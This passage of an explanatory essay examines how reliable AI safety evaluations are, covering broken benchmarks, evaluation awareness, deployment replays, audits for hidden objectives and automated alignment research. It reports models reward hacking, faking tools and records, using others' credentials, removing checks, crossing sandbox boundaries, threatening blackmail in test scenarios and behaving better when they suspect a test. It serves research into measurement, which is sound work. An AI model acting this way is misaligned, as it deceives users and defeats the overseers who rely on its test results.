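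Under the strictest resource limits, infrastructure errors stopped 5.8% of attempts, often because of a brief spike in memory use. Allowing up to three times the recommended resources removed most of these errors but barely changed the score, since most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The agents could now install large software packages or run heavy tests, which in effect made the tasks easier. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline amount raised the score by only 1.54 points.

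Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of differences below 3 points unless they know that the models had the same resources. Repeating the test on the same machines would not expose the problem, because the memory limit would be the same each time. The result probably applies to safety tests that use similar environments, including tests of hacking ability, where tight limits would make a model look less dangerous than it is. It matters little for tests in which a model only answers a question.

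### Broken tasks and shortcuts

Some benchmark tasks give the wrong result no matter how often a model attempts them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Many had hidden checks that required details missing from the instructions, such as a particular name for a new function, so a correct repair could fail.

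If none of those 82 tasks could be passed honestly, the highest honest score on the whole benchmark would be about 84%. The leading score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Even a much better model could then have honestly scored only about three points higher, so the benchmark was compressing real improvements much as K's judge does.

The same benchmark also inflated scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning used knowledge of a later version of the software, which contained the detail the hidden check required. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. A rising score might therefore mean that a model was better at programming or that its training data contained more of the answers.

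OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it as well. The top score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review assisted by AI agents found that 200 of the 731 tasks were broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had checks so incomplete that an unfinished repair would pass.

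These were capability tests, though OpenAI says that such results inform its safety decisions. If K fails a hacking task because the task is faulty, K looks safer than it is. A faulty behaviour test can make K look less safe by penalising it for something reasonable. Azarm and colleagues, for example, interrupted models with a security alert that told them to abandon their task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts as probable tricks because they arrived as user messages and not through the channel reserved for the system's operator, which the researchers couldn't use mid-conversation. They recorded these refusals as the model resisting changes to its goals, but a model that obeyed every such message would be easy to hijack.

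Reward hacking inflates scores in a different way, and METR roughly halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 because of it. Azarm and colleagues saw similar behaviour in ordinary administration tasks. GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to set up a server, then deleted the script that would have checked it. GPT-5-mini couldn't build a database program, so it made a fake one that gave the answers the test expected.

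This can make an improvement in behaviour look like a loss of ability. Suppose K gets credit for 60% of tasks, a sixth of them through cheating. If training stops the cheating and nothing else changes, K's score falls to 50%, and a developer who looks only at the score may conclude that the training damaged the model. In the study by Azarm and colleagues, Grok 4 Fast cheated least, mainly because it gave up on hard tasks after a few turns. It completed at most 43% of tasks, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2. Reviewers have to read a sample of the successful attempts to tell whether a score reflects real successes or cheating. OpenAI wants evaluators to do this every time and to report which successes they disqualified and why.

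### When comparisons survive

A biased judge can still rank models correctly. If m and f are fixed, K's observed failure rate rises whenever its true rate rises, so enough tests will rank two versions of K correctly. The comparison fails when the bias differs between the models, as it did for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, or when the difference in their true failure rates is too small to detect with the number of tests run.

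OpenAI recommends that evaluators comparing two models keep the tasks, scoring, budget and harness the same, or choose a fixed set of harnesses in advance. To find out how capable one model is, it recommends using the strongest set-up a skilled user would plausibly have. When METR expanded its tasks and changed its testing software, it re-evaluated older models so that the effects of those changes would not be mistaken for differences between models.

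The order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard is usually less certain than it appears. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models run in six harnesses. The published confidence intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs. After Messing allowed for models responding differently to different harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, and models far apart on the list may still differ clearly. But a developer shouldn't choose one model over its closest rival because it ranks one place higher.

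### Gains that did not happen

Weak tests can also show improvements that aren't real. Suppose the new training teaches K to begin its answers with a careful disclaimer but leaves its true failure rate at 2%. If the judge is less likely to wrongly flag answers that sound cautious, f might fall from 5% to 4%. K's score would then drop from 6.7% to 5.7%, slightly more than it did when the true failure rate halved. Testing more responses would only make the developer more confident in the false result. To catch the mistake, people would have to label responses from both versions and check whether the judge's error rates had changed. A model that behaves better only when it detects a test would also produce a false gain, but relabelling its test responses would not expose it.

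High average agreement between judges and people doesn't rule out such mistakes. Simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) showed that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo also describes a real judge that had "substantial agreement" with human raters but still produced a highly significant false finding, even though the design included several judges and a separate validation set. To correct for this, Arawjo estimates the judge's bias from a smaller set of human labels and builds that estimate into the test. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 labels.

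Picking the best score from several variants can make random error look like improvement. Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best score, according to research that Messing cites. Messing estimated that, with a single judge and set of instructions, a developer could gain 56 points on the Arena's rating scale by luck alone from picking the best of 27 equally good variants, enough to overtake a close rival. Averaging over several judges and instructions reduced the gain to 32 points.

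A safety team can make the same mistake unintentionally. Suppose K's developer tries ten training recipes, none of which changes the true failure rate of 2%, and tests each on 2,300 responses. The scores will average 6.7%, but the lowest will typically be about 5.9%, almost as low as a version with half the failures would score. If the developer tests that recipe again on new requests, its score will probably rise to about 6.7%.

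## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

More test requests, better judges and repaired tasks would give Model K's developer a more accurate score, but the score would still only describe K's behaviour in the test. Customers will use K under other conditions, where it may behave differently. To find out how differently, researchers have to measure the same behaviour in both settings, which is hard without the developer's usage records. OpenAI published two comparisons of this kind in 2026.

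### Models that did worse in the test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studies how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. It compares six models' success rates in a safety test with their rates in comparable situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether agents respect warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

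People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect the opposite, that a model will behave better when it notices a test. According to Infobae, these models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. So at least one model mistook a user's real work for a test in almost a quarter of real cases.

Awareness of being tested doesn't seem to have caused the gap by itself. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, performance did not change significantly. When they told the models what the evaluation was for, performance changed a lot, and correct and incorrect descriptions of its purpose had opposite effects.

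The most damaging wrong guess was that the test measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Models that made this guess succeeded in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 61.3% for models that correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings. An agent that expects injected instructions has a reason to ignore the warning, because the warning looks like one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned similarly in the Linux study when it rejected security alerts as probable tricks. An agent doing ordinary work probably has less reason to suspect a trick and so accepts the warning.

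Wrong guesses may not explain the whole gap. Overall success in the test was 46.1%. If all attempts had succeeded at the same rate as those with the right guess, that figure would have been about 15 points higher, which is less than half of the largest gap. Even this may overstate the effect of wrong guesses, since the cases where the models guessed wrong could also have been harder in other ways.

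A test like this underestimates how often K behaves well. Suppose K respects warnings in 80% of real situations but only 55% of test cases. Its developer would believe that K ignores nearly half of all warnings and might hold it back or retrain it. If the retraining only taught K to recognise what the test measures, its score would rise, but its behaviour in real work, where it seldom reasons about tests, might stay the same. The test could also miss a real improvement if the new version of K guessed "prompt injection" more often than the old one.

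According to Infobae, the researchers caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models is a small sample. If the warnings in real sessions were plainer than those in the test, part of the gap would reflect a difference in difficulty. The study also covers only one kind of behaviour, and other tests may err in the opposite direction.

The models' ranking carried over from testing to use better than their scores did. OpenAI reported in December 2026 that models with better test results also tended to do better in use, and concluded that the test was still useful for comparing models. K's developer could therefore use such a test to choose between two versions of K even if both scores were more than ten points too low.

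Six models may be too few to rely on this result heavily, since two unrelated rankings of six models agree on at least 10 of the 15 possible pairs about 23% of the time. The gap also varied between models, which can reverse their order. A model that respected warnings in 90% of real cases and had a gap of 37 points would score 53% in the test, while a model with a real rate of 80% and a gap of 10 points would score 70%. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often named a wrong objective, so a ranking is least trustworthy when two models understand the test differently.

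### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Testers can make a test more like real use by building it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. To test K this way, its developer would take random conversations between users and K's predecessor, cut each one off after a user's message and have K write the next response. An automated audit would search K's responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and automated judges would count the known kinds to forecast how often they would occur after release. Once K was released, the same judges would grade its responses to real users, and the developer would compare the results with the forecast.

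Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. They made their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

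The researchers compared the simulation method with two simpler ones. The first used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real requests that had previously led a model to misbehave. These cover only disallowed content, such as sexual or extremist material. In 13 cases, the rate of such content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

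Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test score stayed at 0% while the failure rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of 2.5 to 18.

The second baseline, which was harder to beat, assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common with the new model as with the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so this advantage is hard to use.

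Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which sounds better than it is. Invented facts are far more common than extremist content with every model, so any method that knew this would produce a high correlation. Some individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the method was. The rates are per 100,000 responses:

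| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, whereas assuming no change would have missed a threefold increase. Its forecast was badly wrong for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

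Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live ChatGPT system. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly. They have since fixed what they think was the main cause, so later forecasts may be more accurate.

The same judges graded the replayed and the real responses, so a forecast can predict their verdicts well and still be wrong about harm. This risk is considerable when the rates are so low. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would add about 10 to every figure in the table, almost enough to account for all the calculator hacking seen with GPT-5.2.

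### What a replay leaves out

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. If K calls a tool to open a file or query a server, the result depends on what the file or server contained at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast, so another model has to make up the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model could tell real endings of coding sessions from simulated ones, using about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed the model a real and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But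 even when a simulated ending looks real to the model checking it, the model being tested may not behave as it would in real use. OpenAI warns that models can still spot inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, and get better at this as they become more capable.

OpenAI already publishes results from the method when it releases a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Unlike a benchmark score, this rate lets a customer estimate how many incidents to expect. A company that gave the model 2,000 similar tasks a day should plan for about five.

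However, the customer's tasks would have to resemble those of OpenAI's staff. The main ChatGPT study similarly excluded business accounts, programming sessions, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. Old conversations also reflect what people asked of an older model. If K can work alone for a day, customers will give it jobs that nobody gave its predecessor. OpenAI found a problem of this sort during limited internal use of its long-running model, after tests designed for shorter tasks had missed it.

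Even a perfect forecast of a model's behaviour in use would go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may have caused some of this variation.

Outside evaluators have no access to recent conversations. They can replay WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which gives an auditor some help but is hardly enough to settle a close case.

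Neither method can reliably detect very rare harms, because even replaying a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the uneven sample. This requires some idea of which conversations those are, and it can't help if the danger comes from a new ability that replaying old conversations wouldn't trigger.

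### Which way awareness pushes the result

Replays have a large advantage over traditional tests because the model is less likely to recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify sessions as real use or evaluation. It chose evaluation for 5.4% of real sessions, 5.1% of replayed sessions and at least 98.9% of sessions from each kind of traditional test. Many of the traditional tests were recognisable from their format, such as a request for a file named "solution.py".

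How far awareness distorts a score depends on two things. Let a be the share of test sessions in which K believes it is in a test, and b the share of real sessions in which it believes so. Let r₁ be K's failure rate when it believes this and r₀ its failure rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings:

failure rate in test − failure rate in use = (a − b)(r₁ − r₀)

Suppose a is 80% and b is 10%. The test understates K's failure rate by 7 percentage points if the belief makes K fail 10 points less often, and overstates it by 7 if the belief makes K fail 10 points more often. If the belief doesn't change K's behaviour, as might be true of a well-trained model, the test is accurate however often K recognises it. The developer therefore needs to know how the belief changes K's behaviour as well as how often K holds it.

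Companies publish more about how often models suspect they are being tested than about how this suspicion affects their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

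The 43% is closer to the share of audits in which recognition affected what the model did than to the share it recognised. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal evidence connects awareness to a concrete choice the model made, so a transcript in which the model recognised the audit but acted no differently would score lower. Mythos 5.2 may therefore have recognised well over 43% of the audits. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't tell which way to adjust the audit results.

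How often models recognise tests is uncertain. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Counting how often models write that they are being tested is a particularly weak measure. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never mentioned being in a test, and warns that monitors of written output will miss any awareness that models act on silently. In its experiments, awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, the same trend as in Anthropic's models.

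Researchers can measure the effect by changing what a model believes and observing how it behaves. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of blackmail in test scenarios had fallen to essentially zero. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that when researchers switched off internal patterns associated with ideas such as "fake" and "fictional" and reran a blackmail scenario, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Part of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the model recognising the scenario, which makes Leike's success story somewhat less impressive. Switching off these patterns might also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so the result is suggestive and doesn't show how often the model would threaten blackmail in real use.

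In a much simpler outside test, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice told the model in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the model's predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

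If customers' work resembled the first condition and a developer's tests resembled the second, the tests would understate Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a programming task that contained exploitable flaws by accident. Deliberate traps may be easier to recognise than accidental flaws, and a developer who used only deliberate traps would probably overestimate the model's honesty.

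These results look inconsistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, in which announcing an evaluation had no significant effect. The wording may explain the difference, because peralice also told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about what the testers wanted. Models sometimes look for such hints. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" during a test.

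*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* gives further evidence that a model's guess about what is being tested matters more than its awareness of being tested. It examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on a safety dataset. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning described the prompt as a test of instruction-following than when it described the prompt as a test of the model's limits. Awareness doesn't always distort results, since GPT-5.5 often recognised Apollo's sandbagging test and still answered correctly.

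*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys the remedies, which include more realistic tests, keeping information about evaluations out of training data, and suppressing awareness inside the model. The results of suppression are the riskiest to interpret. If it removes helpful and harmful guesses together, the score could move in either direction, and the developer would not know whether the new score was closer to K's behaviour in use. *a framework for eval awareness* judges a test by whether the model behaves as it would in deployment. By that standard, K's developer could leave K's awareness unchanged and work on making r₁ equal to r₀.

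### Faults that auditors know are there

Some misbehaviour is too rare or too dangerous to study by waiting for it in real use, so OpenAI also uses auditor agents. These are models with a large computing budget that change tasks and environments, watch how the tested model responds, and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI says these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

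The auditors evidently find serious faults, but a list of those faults doesn't show what share they miss. Researchers can estimate that share by starting with a model whose fault they already know.

Williams and colleagues tested their audit on one fault that arose naturally, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. When they later ran the audit on a simulated deployment of that model, it found the problem. They rightly call this limited evidence, because a single success is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, so the audit may still miss rarer faults.

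In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Taken at face value, this is a miss rate of 25%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 81%. The result is also stronger evidence about this fault than about auditing in general, since all four teams were looking for the same one. The failure of the team with the least access should concern outside evaluators, who often work under similar restrictions.

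A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. It may be easier because its makers usually give it a clear theme, whereas a natural fault may be a scattered side effect of training for something else. Auditors who know they are in an exercise also have a reason to keep looking. But researchers can hide a planted fault unusually well. Testing audits on natural faults avoids this artificiality, but the known ones are those that somebody noticed, so an audit that catches all of them could still miss the kind that people generally overlook.

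### Comparing models, estimating rates and excluding dangers

A comparison between two versions is the easiest claim for K's developer to defend. Replays usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly, and in the warnings study, models that did better in the test tended to do better in use. Before relying on a comparison, the developer should read a sample of both versions' reasoning to check how each interpreted the test. If one version's reasoning raises the possibility of prompt injection much more often than the other's, the difference in scores may have little to do with how the versions treat users.

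An ordinary test score is poor evidence of how often a model will fail in use. If K respects warnings in 55% of test cases, the gaps that Hsu and Arnesen found would put its rate in use between about 65% and 92%. Those rates correspond to failure rates of 35% and 8%, which could lead to very different decisions. A replay gives a better estimate. With an error factor of five in either direction, a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 responses means between 2 and 50. That is precise enough if the developer can tolerate 1,000 failures, but not if the limit is 20.

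Neither method can exclude a rare danger. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real responses and found no new kind of misbehaviour. On their assumptions, this rules out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 responses. Misbehaviour just below that rate would still appear about 2,900 times in 100 million responses. One of the assumptions is that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and the only evidence for this is the one successful search for calculator hacking.

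OpenAI wants adversarial auditing to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases, partly because auditors can look for dangers that ordinary use rarely reveals. Reviewers of such a case would need to know what share of known faults the auditors catch, and how closely those faults resemble the ones that the system being assessed might have.

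## Whether the next unit of effort belongs in evaluation or in training

Suppose Model K's developer can fund one more project before deciding whether to release K. It could improve the tests or run another round of safety training. The better choice depends largely on what the developer would do differently afterward.

### What a test result is worth

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the amount by which it could reduce expected loss if the decision-maker used it optimally. By this definition, even a very accurate test is worthless if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before building it.

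Suppose that releasing K gains 1 if K is safe and loses L if K is dangerous, and that holding K back gains and loses nothing. As before, the prior probability of danger is 10%, the miss rate M is 20% and the false alarm rate F is 5%. If the developer releases K only after a pass, the expected value is:

value = (1 − prior) × (1 − F) − prior × M × L

The first term is the gain from safe models that pass, and the second is the loss from dangerous models that the test misses. Here is the value for a moderate loss and for a severe one:

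| | L = 20 | L = 200 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current test and current model | 0.46 | −3.1 |
| Miss rate halved to 10% | 0.66 | −1.1 |
| Prior halved to 5% | 0.70 | −1.1 |
| Both halved | 0.80 | −0.1 |
| Miss rate cut to 1% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Prior cut to 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.91 |

When L is 20, releasing K without a test would be worth −1.1, so the developer would hold it back. The test makes release worthwhile, so the whole 0.46 is due to it. Improving either the test or the model helps, but halving the prior helps slightly more because it also gives the developer more safe models to release.

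When L is 200, release after a pass has a negative value, so the developer should hold K back whatever the test shows, and the test has no value. Training that halves the prior doesn't change this, and even halving both the prior and the miss rate isn't quite enough. To justify release after a pass, the developer needs a miss rate below about 4.3% with the current model, or a prior below about 2.3% with the current test.

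A test can also be worthless because the model is already safe enough. If the prior probability of danger is 0.1% and L is 20, a failed test raises it to only 1.6%, and release is still worth 0.67. The developer would release K after either result, so it might as well skip the test.

In these calculations, L is the harm to everyone. A developer that counted only its own losses, and left out harm to people who never use K, would set L too low and might wrongly conclude that its current tests were good enough.

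### How anyone could know the prior

With a 0.1% prior probability that K is dangerous, K would be worth releasing with the current test even if L were 200. But the developer needs good reason to believe that prior. If training made K that safe but the evidence didn't justify a prior below 10%, a careful developer would hold K back even though it was worth releasing.

No developer has built nearly enough comparable models to be confident from their safety record alone that the next one is safe. By the rule of succession, which Littlewood and Strigini used for software, a developer with no other information would need 998 acceptable models in a row to put the next one's chance of being dangerous at 0.1%. The confidence would have to rest on an argument about how the training works and how well its effects generalise, and the evidence for that argument would come largely from experiments and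 tests.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains why this evidence is hard to get for very capable systems. Researchers can't safely test such a system where it could do serious harm, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and probes of a model's internal states. They then judge how much these proxies reveal about alignment. Their judgment can be systematically wrong, and further experiments may not expose the error before deployment.

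A very low miss rate is also hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that its assessment misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, the developer would have to test it on 299 such models and catch every one. So for severe harms, both routes to release require evidence that K's developer probably doesn't have.

### How measurement limits training

Developers also use test scores to decide how to train. Suppose K's developer tries k training methods, tests each resulting model once and keeps the one with the best score. How much better is the winner than an average method? If the methods' true effects and the test's errors are independent and both normally distributed, the expected answer is:

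real gain = i(k) × √reliability × true spread

The true spread is the standard deviation of the methods' real effects. Reliability has the same meaning as in Spearman's formula. The factor i(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. With a true spread of 4 points, the results are:

| Methods tried | Reliability of the test | Apparent gain | Real gain |
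|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.25 | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 20.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

Using the better test helps more than trying ten times as many methods. With the poor test, whose reliability is 0.25, the developer would have to try over 200 methods to get the same benefit. The poor test also makes the winning method's improvement look about four times as large as it is, so a developer who compared the two tests by measured improvement would choose the worse one.

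If the errors are purely random, averaging 13 runs of the poor test would raise its reliability to 0.81. Training 10 models and testing each 13 times would therefore produce a larger gain than training 100 and testing each once. It would also be cheaper, unless a test run cost more than three times as much as a training run.

Better measurement helps much less if the methods all work about equally well. Even a perfect test would then help the developer pick a method only slightly better than the rest, so the developer needs ideas for better methods.

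The formula no longer holds when methods can game the test, because the errors then depend on the method. Suppose each method has a 2% chance of exploiting a flaw in the test, and that any method that does so gets the top score but is no better than average. With a reliability of 0.81, trying 10 methods still produces an average gain of 4.5 points. For 100 methods, the formula gives a gain of 9.0 points, but the actual average is only 1.2 because there is an 87% chance that at least one method exploits the flaw. A developer therefore has a greater need for a test that methods can't game when it tries more of them.

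### Agents that looked for a better way to supervise

In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents carried out this kind of search. In the April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People would face a similar problem in supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

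In the main version, a small model judged which of two chat responses was better, with many mistakes, and the agents had to train a larger model from those judgments. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and shared results on a forum. In five days, or 800 agent-hours, they recovered 0.97.

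The agents' methods transferred unevenly to other problems. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another leading method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. The summary calls this idea the agents' most effective, but according to the full report it recovered only 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment. Its failure on Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore weaker evidence against the best method than the summary implies.

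The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Some extracted hidden labels by changing one answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they fixed one flaw, the agents found others.

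Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries, but their experience shows that such a test is hard to protect. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Test data from a different source didn't always expose the shortcuts, because it contained some of the same patterns.

### Agents that did safety training

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), examined safety training. It covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open-weight model. Each method used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

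The researchers did more to prevent gaming this time. The agents knew which three to five benchmarks would determine their score but never saw the questions. For each benchmark, the researchers measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. The method's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. A monitor read the code before each training run, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

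According to Anthropic, the agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For each of the ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about. The methods researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits.

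Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers couldn't. Luck probably also contributed to the agents' result, which is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores for each fault. In a fairer comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

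An automated check for cheating flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three for its fault, but none of the results the researchers reported came from a flagged method. The check relied on Claude models, so it may miss some of the same problems that the agents miss.

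The check on general abilities was less successful. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, and for five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. The rule rejected a method only if its confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's, which required a drop of about 11 to 13 points. An ordinary test of the difference between two percentages would have flagged drops of about 8 or 9 points. The agents' safety gains therefore came with a loss in instruction following that a stricter test would have detected.

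Chen and colleagues first titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and wrote in the abstract that the methods worked "while preserving general capability". In the later version, they dropped "reliably", limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures and wrote that the methods "largely" preserve capability. They had also written that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works, but now refer to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. The new wording is more accurate, because benchmarks are fallible too and the agents can work only on faults that somebody has already learned to measure.

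### Training one Claude model with another

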